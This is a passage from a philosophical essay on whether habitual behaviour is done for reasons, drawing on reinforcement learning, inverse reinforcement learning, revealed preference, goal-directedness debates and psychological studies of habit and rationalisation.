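Desires are part of the history too. The connection formed because she wanted light on all those evenings, so that want helps explain what she does tonight, but it doesn't follow that it gives her a reason now. Suppose the electrician installed the doorbell for a previous owner who liked to know when visitors came, and the present owner can't stand the noise. The bell rings today because somebody wanted it to, but the present owner has no reason to want it to ring. With the light switch, the past and present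 wants belong to the same person, which may be why the history feels more relevant. Still, a want that someone has dropped doesn't become a reason merely because she used to have it.

Dretske's conditions also don't require the behaviour to have been rewarded. In Collins's experiment, some people kept returning to one wrong key when they saw a picture of a cat. Some internal state presumably indicated the cat, and they came to press the key in that state because the cat had been there when they pressed it before. They seem to meet the conditions, or come very close, although pressing that key had never been correct. A history of learning can therefore explain an act by what the agent registered, even if nothing in that history counted in favour of the act.

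Daniel Dennett raised a different problem when he asked why learning should have to establish the connection, since evolution or a designer could establish the same one. Butlin notes that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change. Butlin admits that these unwelcome results don't fully justify the requirement.

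Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers a better justification. He thinks that an agent must control what it does, and that it acquires this control by learning. In one of his examples, a simple program plays a defender in a game. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step, and the defender must move to the same place to block it. The arrows mean nothing to the defender at first, but as successful blocks make some responses more likely, control passes from the program's designers to the program. Räz says that the program then owns the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and he deliberately doesn't require it to own any reasons.

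When the driver turns left out of habit on Sunday, the slip is her own doing in a way that a sneeze is not, because she formed the habit herself over many mornings. But the habit can be hers without her having a reason for what it makes her do.

### When a reinforcement learner counts as an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, its designers supplied the correct label, and an algorithm adjusted the network to make that label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity in the trained network will correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, the network learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it isn't pursuing any goal and few people would call it an agent.

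According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which an agent produces because it contributes to good results over a series of actions. AlexNet's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's action affects the situation it faces next, and it has to learn which actions lead to situations where reward is available.

In an example from Haas, grinding coffee beans is not rewarding in itself but comes to have a high expected value because it leads to coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 10, the alternative is a biscuit worth 2, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first morning, drinking the coffee raises the cached value of drinking it from 0 to 5. On the second, grinding the beans leads to something with a cached value of 5, so the value of grinding rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than the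 value of the biscuit. A learner that considered only the immediate result would choose the biscuit every morning.

In Butlin's sense, she grinds the beans because grinding leads to coffee. But this "because" refers to the past. If she gives up coffee on her doctor's advice and no longer wants any, the stored value of grinding doesn't change, and she may still grind beans the next morning. Her behaviour is still instrumental, since the response exists only because it used to lead to reward. Butlin's criterion explains why such a learner counts as an agent, but it doesn't give her a reason to grind the beans.

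In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) separates minimal agency from action for reasons. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He then singles out those that use a model of their environment to search forward through the consequences of their actions, and says that what they are capable of "may reasonably be called action for reasons". This fits the belief-and-desire test, because such a system uses something like a belief about what an action leads to and something like a desire for the result.

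It is harder to say whether an agent using a successor representation acts for a reason. The rat in the hall with two doorways relies on stored predictions and doesn't search forward. If acting for a reason requires forward search, the rat has no reason for its choice. On the belief-and-desire test it apparently has one, since its choice depends on what it expects and what it now wants. That seems the better answer, because someone who remembers that the left-hand door leads to the kitchen, and goes through it because she is hungry, has a reason even if she calculates nothing. The rat will sometimes overlook a better option, such as the salt it never used to want, but people who act for reasons do this too.

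The network that learned to plan in Sokoban, by contrast, has something like beliefs about the effects of its moves, but no desire that could change if putting boxes on targets lost its value.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if it acted in different ways. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents, but it excludes a learner that has only cached values. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) gives some reason to resist such a demanding starting point. She observes that philosophers have usually modelled all agency on human intentional action, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms. Haas mentions a baby plover that learns to survive by hopping around its surroundings. If the chick learned only cached values,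 it would still be looking for food and getting better at finding it, and we would need some word for what it was doing.

The dispute matters less for human habits than for plovers. The person at the switch can imagine what would happen if she left it alone, so she is an agent on any of these views. But it is still unclear whether she used that ability when she reached for the switch.

Someone could also take the opposite view, that even a purely model-free agent can intend what it does, although intent ordinarily suggests planning and some grasp of cause and effect. An experienced pickpocket's hand may go to an open bag before he has thought about it, but nobody would accept "I wasn't planning anything" as proof that he didn't mean to steal. If years of success have shaped his response so that it reliably gets wallets, it seems natural to say that he intends to get them.

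Unlike the pickpocket, who knows what he is after, a purely model-free agent has no record of what it is after. We could say what it intends only by looking at the rewards that produced the value. If those rewards were pellets, we would have to say that the agent still intends to get pellets after it has come to dislike them. Attributing this intention to the agent might help an observer predict its behaviour, but an intention that the agent's own dislike can't affect is not much like a reason.

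### Reward as a record of what mattered

So far, we have treated reward as something that happens to an agent. If reward depends on what the agent cares about, a history of reward is also a history of things going well by the agent's own standards.

There is a good argument that it does depend on this. Haas describes what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The designer of an artificial agent decides what counts as reward and sends the agent a number. No one does this for animals. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, and the brain itself has to give them worth. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also set goals for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward depends partly on how far they are from those goals. Haas assumes only that the mind, rather than the person, gives sensations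 their subjective worth, and she leaves open how.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada thinks that an agent's reward function, the rule that gives each outcome its reward, determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. If the function ranks cheese above grapes, the agent might still get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But Sripada argues that it can't choose grapes if it knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes. Experience can teach the agent how to get cheese but not to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard against which it learns.

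Reward may not match what a person cares about for its own sake as closely as this suggests. Overeating and drunkenness, Thorndike's examples, are rewarding to many people who wish they weren't. Sripada allows that new things can become rewarding. A boy who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may become attached to a football team, and its victories then reward him directly. But on this view, the innate basis from which such attachments develop can't change.

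If Sripada is even roughly right, cached values don't supply an agent's reasons. A cached value may have been accurate for years, but once the action no longer brings the reward, that value gives the agent no reason to take it.

The timetable comparison also points to the best case for saying that a history of reward can supply a reason. People have good reason to rely on a timetable that has always been right, unless they have heard about a cancellation. Similarly, a strong pull towards an action may be evidence that the action has usually turned out well. An experienced cook who feels that a sauce needs more salt has some reason to add it, even if she can't say why. This evidence from her history loses its force when she learns something more specific, such as that her guest is on a low-salt diet. The person at the switch has evidence on an ordinary evening that flipping it is a good idea,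 but at the nursery what she knows about the baby outweighs that evidence.

This gives a history of reward a modest role in reasoning. But the cook treats her feeling as a sign that the sauce needs salt, while someone who flips a switch without thinking has evidence available and doesn't use it.

### Moral aversion as a cached value

It would matter a great deal if some moral judgements worked like the light switch. In the best-known pair of examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think he may turn the trolley but must not push the man, although either act kills one person and saves five.

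Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that aversion to harmful acts is a cached value. People learn early in life that pushing someone leads to tears, anger and punishment, so pushing acquires a strongly negative value. Operating a switch has no such history. Some invented numbers show how this could lead a person to approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the man. Suppose planning gives each action a value of +4, for the four extra people who survive, while the cached value is −10 for pushing and 0 for operating a switch. If she gives planning and caching equal weight, turning the trolley has a combined value of +2 and pushing the man has one of −3. She would approve of pushing only if she gave planning a weight above about 0.71.

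If the aversion is a cached value, it should survive devaluation. A woman who has to point a replica pistol at a friend's forehead and pull the trigger may well hesitate, even though she knows that it can't fire and that her friend has agreed to take part. We can explain why she learned to feel this way, since the actions that the aversion normally discourages are terrible, but that explanation isn't a reason to think that pulling this trigger would hurt anyone.

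Peter Railton takes a different view of such feelings in a 2017 paper whose title places the affective system "at the core of our capacity to act for a reason". He argues that learned feelings can draw on models of what actions lead to, so they can track what matters in a situation. On this view, a person's unease on the footbridge might come from a rapid sense of what could follow, such as the man struggling or the push failing to stop the trolley. Her unease would then be a response to reasons, even if she couldn't put them into words.

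The two views make different predictions. If the feeling comes from a model of outcomes, it should weaken as soon as the woman learns that the pistol is a replica, whereas a cached value should change only after she has pulled the trigger a few times and seen that nothing happens. The views also differ on harmful acts that nobody has ever punished her for, such as typing an unfamiliar command that turns off a patient's ventilator. A model of the outcome would give her a reason to hesitate, whereas a cached value for typing would not.

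Hesitation over the replica would not refute Railton, though. The woman might still imagine her friend flinching, or wonder whether somebody has mixed up the pistols. Studies of people who keep pressing for a snack they have supposedly had enough of face the same difficulty, because the experimenter may not have removed everything that mattered to them. The feeling might also come from both sources, as choices in the two-step task seem to.

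The aversion would still have value as evidence on Cushman's view. A person who has learned over many years not to push people has learned something true about pushing, so her reluctance is good evidence that a push will turn out badly. In real life, she could rarely be as sure as she is supposed to be in the example that pushing the man would save five people. If she does know this, her reluctance is weaker evidence. One might still think it wrong to push him because it uses him as a means or violates his rights, but the argument would then have to rest on those considerations. The fact that pushing feels terrible would not settle the matter.

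### A reason to learn a response and a reason to act now

People can act for a reason without thinking about it first. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from actions that people perform because they take them to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver notice her, but there can still be a particular reason why she runs. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that even animals without concepts can have their own reasons for action. So if a habitual action isn't done for a reason, the lack of reflection isn't enough to explain why.

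Butterfill's discussion also suggests how a history could determine someone's reasons. His example is Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. On an account Butterfill takes from Ruth Millikan, Ashwin's reasons depend on what made earlier actions of this type succeed, whereas most philosophers would say that his own beliefs determine them. People have cheered others up with lilies before, partly because the recipients liked lilies, and these successes are why Ashwin buys lilies now. So on this account, Sarah's liking lilies is a reason for what he does.

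This account distinguishes the two drives, which a bare appeal to past reward could not do. The driver's earlier left turns succeeded because she was going to work. That fact holds again on Monday and can serve as a reason to turn left, but it doesn't hold on Sunday. The history shows what would count as a reason for turning left, and whether she has one depends on the facts that day.

But the account was not meant for habits, and Butterfill groups learned responses to stimuli with reflexes, outside purposive action. The runner would have stayed where she was if the bus had not been leaving, whereas a distracted driver's turn on Monday may not depend on her reason for making it.

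We should therefore distinguish the claim that there was a reason why she learned a response from the claim that she has a reason to make it now. The first is true because the light was useful on those evenings, even if she never decided to learn the response, and this will always be part of the explanation of her habit. The second depends on her present situation and can become false, for example if a baby is asleep in the room. Even if both claims are true, she may not be acting for the reason she has.

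| Case | Did something favour learning the response? | Is there a reason to do it now? | Is it done for that reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light after thinking about it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turning on a light from habit on an ordinary evening | Yes | Yes | Only if the wish for light makes a difference |
| Turning on the nursery light from habit | Yes | No | No |
| Returning to the wrong key for the cat | No | No | No |

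The ordinary evening is the hardest of these cases to judge, because everything the person does is consistent with her having acted for a reason. She wants light, knows what the switch does, and flips it. To find out whether she flipped it because she wanted light, we would have to know whether she would still have flipped it on an evening when she didn't want light.

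## Can any behaviour be fitted with values after the fact?

An observer who knows only what someone did can often think of values that would have made it sensible. The person who turned on the nursery light may have cared more about seeing the cot than about the baby's sleep, or she may enjoy flipping switches. If an observer could always find such values, it would mean little that a habit fitted them. Whether this is possible depends on what he allows the values to be about. Economists usually restrict what values can be about, so they can find that a person's choices don't fit any stable values.

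### Choices that no preferences fit

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another likes the first at least as much. Camerer (2004) explains in *How can neuroscience inform economics* that the theory avoids circularity by assuming that people are consistent, so someone who has revealed that she prefers A to B should not later choose B over A.

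Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2. A shopper buys one apple and two loaves for £5, although two apples and one loaf would have cost £4. She could have bought that basket and spent the remaining pound on another apple. If she prefers more food to less, she must prefer the basket she bought to the cheaper one. The next week, apples cost £2 and loaves cost £1. She buys two apples and one loaf for £5, although her previous basket would have cost £4. By the same reasoning, she must prefer two apples and one loaf. No stable ranking can place each basket above the other.

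Sydney Afriat proved a general version of this test in 1967. A list of purchases fits stable preferences, with more always better, exactly when we can find a utility U for each purchase and a positive number λ (lambda) that satisfy the following condition for every pair of purchases i and j:

U(j) ≤ U(i) + λ(i) × [cost of basket j − cost of basket i]

The costs use the prices at the time of purchase i, and λ(i) is how much an extra pound was worth to the shopper then. In the example, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 whichever purchase we start from. The condition therefore requires both U(2) ≤ U(1) − λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) − λ(2). Adding these gives λ(1) + λ(2) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both are positive.

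Economists can also measure how badly a shopper fails the test. This shopper's inconsistency disappears if we ignore any saving of up to a fifth of what she spent, so moderate carelessness could explain it.

A shopper who buys the same basket every week out of habit will always pass Afriat's test, even if she stopped liking the food months ago and hasn't noticed. The bracket in Afriat's condition is zero for every pair of her purchases, so we can give all of them the same utility.

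Even a shopper who fails the test can be defended if we relax the assumptions. Her tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or she may prefer whichever food is more expensive. Either could be true of a real person. But if we allow any change of taste, and count a loaf at £2 as a different good from a loaf at £1, no purchases could conflict with the theory.

### Values attached to the act itself

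Reinforcement learning has an even simpler way to make any behaviour look rational. We can give an agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does in each state, and 0 for doing anything else. If the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that follows its policy forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. Departing from the policy at any point would earn it less, so the policy is the best possible one by these values, whatever that policy is.

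Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. He was responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because a system that makes consistent choices must act as if it maximises such a function. He gave the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Its behaviour perfectly maximises a reward for twitching, but it would be odd to say that it is trying to twitch. If its battery were running down, the robot would do nothing to recharge it, even though recharging would let it twitch for longer.

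*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this point, noting that every object perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the effects it actually has and 0 to any others. But it argues that when it is a *good idea* to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. Supposing that a chess player wants to win is useful because we can then predict moves in positions we have never seen, whereas from supposing that the robot values twitching we learn only that it will twitch, which we already knew. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also replies to Shah, arguing that considerations of consistency still push agents towards having goals.

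Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, suggested a link between this debate and psychologists' work on habit. Two players of noughts and crosses could make the same moves, one by working out what each move would lead to and the other by looking up every move in a table. Only the first seems to be pursuing a goal. Shimi proposed that the goal-directed player is the one using model-based control, though he left open whether goal-directedness and model-based control are exactly the same.

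On this proposal, the robot isn't goal-directed, because it doesn't use a model to choose its twitches. But an observer can't apply the proposal with only a record of the moves. He would have to look inside the players or change the game, for example by announcing that the loser now gets the prize. Even then, an agent with a successor representation could adjust to the new prize without searching ahead, so the proposal would need a rule for whether such an agent counts as goal-directed.

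### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Researchers have used it with human demonstrations to help machines learn tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down everything that matters. We do something similar when we guess what someone wants from what she does.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose we know an agent's policy and what each action leads to, and assume that the policy is optimal. In every state, the action the agent takes must then lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to:

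Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s, and a is any other action. V(s′) is the value of state s′ to an agent that keeps following its policy. The unknown rewards determine V, so the condition limits what those rewards could be.

Many different sets of values usually fit the same behaviour. If a rat always chooses a lever that produces a pellet over a chain that produces sugar water, and the trial then ends, we learn only that the pellet is worth at least as much to the rat as the sugar water. Values of 10 and 6 fit, as do 1 and 0, or −3 and −50. Zero for both also fits, because the rat then loses nothing by pressing the lever. In any environment, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

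We could rule out rewards that are all zero by requiring the observed policy to be better than every alternative. But as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of Ng and Russell's paper, notes, rewards as close to zero as we like would still fit. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing the rewards that make the observed actions beat the next best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This gives an answer, but only by using a rule of thumb to choose among explanations that fit equally well.

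Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguities that don't matter from those that further experiments can remove. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in every environment, so they differ only in units. An experimenter can learn more about the rat by changing what its actions lead to. Suppose getting nothing is worth 0 and a pellet is worth 1. If the rat prefers guaranteed sugar water to a 50 per cent chance of a pellet, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of a pellet to the sugar water, then sugar water is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further choice can halve this range.

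Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs relatively few experiments to recover an agent's rewards, apart from their units. However, no experiment can rule out that the agent values everything equally, since such an agent might do anything.

In practice, an experimenter can rarely redesign everything. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically fit a given source of data, even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how to remove this ambiguity for agents that benefit from varying their choices. Observing such an agent with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal its rewards up to a constant. These methods all depend on knowing how the agent gets from its values to its actions, which is what is in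 dispute when someone acts from habit.

### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer can infer about an agent's values from its behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function, which represents its values, and a "planner", which can be any rule for turning those values into behaviour, including a habitual one. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner, just as the first of two numbers that add up to 10 can be anything if the second can be too.

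Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets even after an illness has made it dislike them. At least three combinations of values and a decision rule would produce this behaviour.

| What the rat values | How it chooses | Why it presses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding pellets | By habit | Pressing earned food it used to like |
| Pressing, for its own sake | It takes the action it values most | Pressing is the best action available |
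| Not pressing, for its own sake | It takes the action it values least | Pressing is the worst action available |

Psychologists would favour the habit explanation, and most people would think it absurd that a rat always does what it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these judgements must come from something other than the rat's behaviour. They also describe an agent that values nothing but follows a rule that produces the observed behaviour.

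Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't rule out the empty explanation that an agent values doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Any explanation that fits must allow us to work out the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Given that description, a program needs only a few more lines to specify an agent that values doing exactly what it does and takes the action it values most. The empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any that fits can be.

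Choosing the simplest account of someone's behaviour doesn't even settle whether she wants a thing or its opposite. If we take any sensible account of a person's values and how she chooses, and reverse both the values and the way her choices depend on them, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. An observer who relied on simplicity would have no more reason to think that the person at the nursery door wants the baby to sleep than that she wants it to wake up.

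These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the empty ones. One reason they give is that it would have to describe every human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

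Brains may well contain something like stored values and a process for using them, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain these too. Even then, an observer couldn't infer her values from her behaviour alone, because he could use the same program to describe what she does and then add the empty explanation that she values doing it. To favour the sensible explanation, he has to consider how the behaviour comes about as well as whether the explanation fits.

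### What narrows the choice

The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. More experiments alone can't remove it, but they can rule out many explanations if we make modest assumptions.

One such assumption is that values stay the same across settings. If the rat values pressing for its own sake, it should press a lever that has never produced food, and perhaps run down a corridor to reach one. If it doesn't, we could say it values pressing only this lever, in this chamber, after this training. But each exception makes the value less useful for predicting the rat's other behaviour.

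Outcome devaluation also assumes that rats usually eat what they want and leave what they don't. Experimenters rely on this when they infer from a rat's refusal of pellets in its home cage that it no longer wants them. A rat that always does what it likes least might refuse the pellets because it likes them. We can appeal to biology to exclude this possibility, since drinking when thirsty keeps a rat alive, and evolution is unlikely to have produced an animal that hated everything it needed to do but did it anyway. This is a good argument, but it uses information about how animals evolved as well as how they behave.

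Response times can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. In the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people reverted to an outdated response mainly when they were rushed. If they had valued that response for its own sake, they would have had no reason to give it up when they had time to think.

An observer can also state what kinds of error he expects. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a person turns on the nursery light on nine evenings out of ten while the baby is asleep. An observer using this method would infer that light is worth about 2.2 units more to her than darkness, because her odds of turning it on are 9 to 1 and e to the power of 2.2 is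 about 9. Observing more evenings would make him more confident in this wrong answer, because habit makes her repeat the same mistake.

A model that allows for habit can avoid this error, but it needs evidence that separates habit from desire, such as what she says at the door or what she does on her first evening in a new house. Without that evidence, the observer could attribute any action he found strange to habit, which would explain as little as attributing it to a love of switches.

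People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that they must share beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Those beliefs can be inaccurate. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* reports an experiment in which participants watched an agent take the same route either two or eight times, then predicted whether it would use a new shortcut. They expected habit more often after eight repetitions, but 86 per cent still predicted the shortcut, compared with 94 per cent after two. In studies of people in virtual mazes, most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that people expect others to be more rational than they are.

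### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure whether it is useful to attribute goals to a system. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations for a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device that responds to inputs by fixed rules, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal. An observer starts with a probability for each and updates both as the system acts. The observer should judge the twitching robot to be a device if "always twitch" is a simpler rule than any goal that would explain the twitching. The result depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how likely he thinks they are at the start.

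Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues proposed another measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some amount of error, than by treating all its options as equally likely. Suppose a rat has two levers, one that produces pellets and one that produces nothing, and it chooses the pellet lever nine times out of ten. Assuming that it wants pellets and errs one time in ten improves our predictions by about 0.53 bits per choice. A rat that always chose the pellet lever would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

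We can't tell a habit from a desire by the score alone. If the rat comes to dislike pellets but keeps choosing the same lever nine times out of ten, it still scores 0.53 for the goal of getting pellets. Suppose it also refuses pellets nine times out of ten when we offer them in its home cage. If one goal, with one level of error, has to explain its behaviour in both places, our best prediction is that it will take pellets half the time, and the score falls to zero.

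This is a strength of the measure, but it also means the result depends on which situations the researcher includes and which goals he allows. The measure makes these choices explicit, but he still has to make them. If he allowed "pressing in the chamber and refusing in the cage" as a goal, the score would return to 0.53. A system could also score highly because it pursued a goal reliably in familiar surroundings, then behave quite differently elsewhere.

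### Two economic models of habit

Economists disagree, for similar reasons, about how to explain habits. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a model of rational addiction, in which people consider how consuming something now will affect how much they want it later. Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, offer a biological basis for such theories by specifying when forming a habit is optimal for an animal.

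To illustrate rational addiction, suppose a person who never drinks coffee has a well-being of 4 on a day without it and 5 on a day with one cup, so the cup is worth 1 to her. After a month of daily coffee, her well-being is 1 without it and 4 with it. The cup is now worth 3, although she is worse off than before in both cases. She keeps drinking coffee because her past drinking has made each new cup more valuable to her. In the model, she foresees all this and may still start if early enjoyment matters enough to her.

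Peter Landry, Ryan Webb and Colin Camerer proposed a "neural autopilot" model, in which a person keeps running estimates of how rewarding a product is and how reliable that reward has been. Camerer explains in *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications* that a habit forms when reward prediction errors approach zero. If the average size of these errors rises above a threshold, the person goes back to comparing her options.

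Suppose a shopper expects a tin of tuna to be worth 5 to her. Her average surprise, the gap between the worth she expects and the worth she gets, is 2, and she buys from habit whenever it is below 0.6. If each new tin counts for half of the average, three tins worth exactly 5 reduce it to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, so she starts buying from habit after the second. A bad tin worth 2 would then surprise her by 3, raising the average to about 1.6 and making her compare brands again. A tin worth 8 would have the same effect, because only the size of the surprise matters in the model, so improving a product could lose it some habitual customers.

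The models also make different predictions about prices. If a shop announces that coffee will cost more next month, a rational addict should start to cut down today, because each cup she drinks now will make her want more coffee when it is expensive. A shopper on autopilot should keep buying as usual until something surprises her. She should also miss a discount on a rival brand, because she isn't comparing brands. Camerer and Li, in *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, consider the autopilot model's predictions about changes in price and quality especially interesting.

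Supermarket records could help to test these predictions, and Webb and colleagues have used purchases of canned tuna. But repeat buying can have many causes. Pakes (2023), in a comment on *A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit*, lists several, including learning, differences between shoppers that the researcher can't observe, and a reasonable decision to be inattentive. Someone who buys the same brand for years may like it best. A shopper who ignores a discount may be on autopilot, or she may have decided that checking prices isn't worth her time. If economists assume that she prefers to avoid the effort of attention, they can describe much of her autopilot behaviour as rational.

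One model may not explain every purchase. Bernheim and Rangel argue in *From Neuroscience to Public Policy* that people who consume addictive substances sometimes act rationally and sometimes make a mistake. If so, a model that fits a person's average consumption could still be wrong about many of the times she consumes.

Events that force people out of their routines offer a better test. If a brand disappears from the shelves for a month, someone who liked it best should return to it when it comes back, while someone who bought it out of habit may discover a rival she prefers and stay with it. A research project listed on the grants database Grantome planned to use the Covid lockdowns in this way. It would estimate how quickly each person forms habits, and how much it takes to break them, from messages on the Chinese social network Weibo and exercise and sleep records from Fitbit devices.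 But lockdowns also change people's income, worries and free time, so someone who gives up an old routine may no longer want what it used to bring.

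## Why do people invent reasons for their habits, and does it help them?

An observer who doesn't allow for habit will credit people with desires they don't have. People often seem to make the same mistake about themselves. When asked why they did something, they give what would have been a good reason, whether or not it influenced them. Psychologists have usually treated this as a failing, but Cushman argues that it is often useful, because people can learn from a habit by inventing reasons for it.

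### Stockings and faces

In a 1977 review, as Cushman summarises it, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson claimed that people are often unaware of what causes their behaviour, and explain it using everyday theories about why people act. On this view, even a correct explanation is usually an inference. In an experiment they published the following year, 52 shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but gave reasons that had nothing to do with position.

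Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions what this shows. Shoppers who didn't know that the experimenter was interested in position may have failed to mention it even if they could have. He adds that an implausible answer may be reasonable when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of several identical pairs you prefer. Someone might knowingly pick a pair arbitrarily and be too embarrassed to say so.

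Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided some of these doubts in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants saw photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. They usually missed the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been their reasons for the original choice. The experiment shows how easily people can invent reasons, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

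### Coffee and tiredness

Neither experiment involved habits. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) suspected that people overlook habit as a cause of their behaviour and credit inner states such as mood instead. This would be surprising, because surroundings trigger habits, and people readily attribute their own behaviour to their surroundings.

The researchers studied coffee drinking in 112 American college students. According to USC Today, a publication of Wood's university, the students thought tiredness was about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink coffee. The researchers then followed them for a week, recording their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours. Habit influenced their drinking as strongly as tiredness did. An online experiment on helping, with 809 adults, showed a similar gap between what people said influenced them and what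 predicted their behaviour.

*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* also reports that people still overlooked habit when they had an incentive to be accurate and when they were explaining someone else's behaviour, so they seem unlikely to have been mainly trying to make themselves look good. They may expect behaviour to have a reason, like the participants who predicted that an agent would abandon a familiar route for a shortcut.

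Everyday experience may do little to correct a mistaken explanation of a habit. Suppose a student drinks coffee every morning for 20 days and is tired on 16 of them. Tiredness looks like a good explanation because she can remember 16 mornings when she was tired and had coffee. To see that tiredness makes no difference, she would have to notice that she also had coffee on the four mornings when she wasn't tired.

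However, the studies show what predicts behaviour, not what causes it. Students with a strong coffee habit may also like coffee more or depend more on caffeine, so a measure of habit could partly reflect what they want. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on another article by Wood and colleagues, argues that they dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. If the student has coffee every morning because she expects to enjoy it, she is right that she has a reason, though it isn't the tiredness she cites.

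### Explanations for compulsions

Inventing a reason could do more harm when the habit is a compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have obsessions, which are persistent unwanted thoughts such as a fear of contamination, and compulsions, such as repeatedly washing their hands. On the conventional view, the obsession comes first and the person washes to reduce the danger or relieve her anxiety. Gillan and Sahakian, in *Which is the driver, the obsessions or the compulsions, in OCD?*, suggest that the compulsion may come first, as a habit, and that the obsession may arise from the person's attempt to make sense of it.

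Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, draw part of their evidence from an experiment on avoidance habits, much like the one in which people pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks. Some patients who felt driven to keep avoiding a shock concluded that they must have had something to fear. They relate this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their beliefs and desires. Someone who has just washed her hands for the tenth time can't undo the washing, but she can make it seem reasonable by deciding that her hands were dirty.

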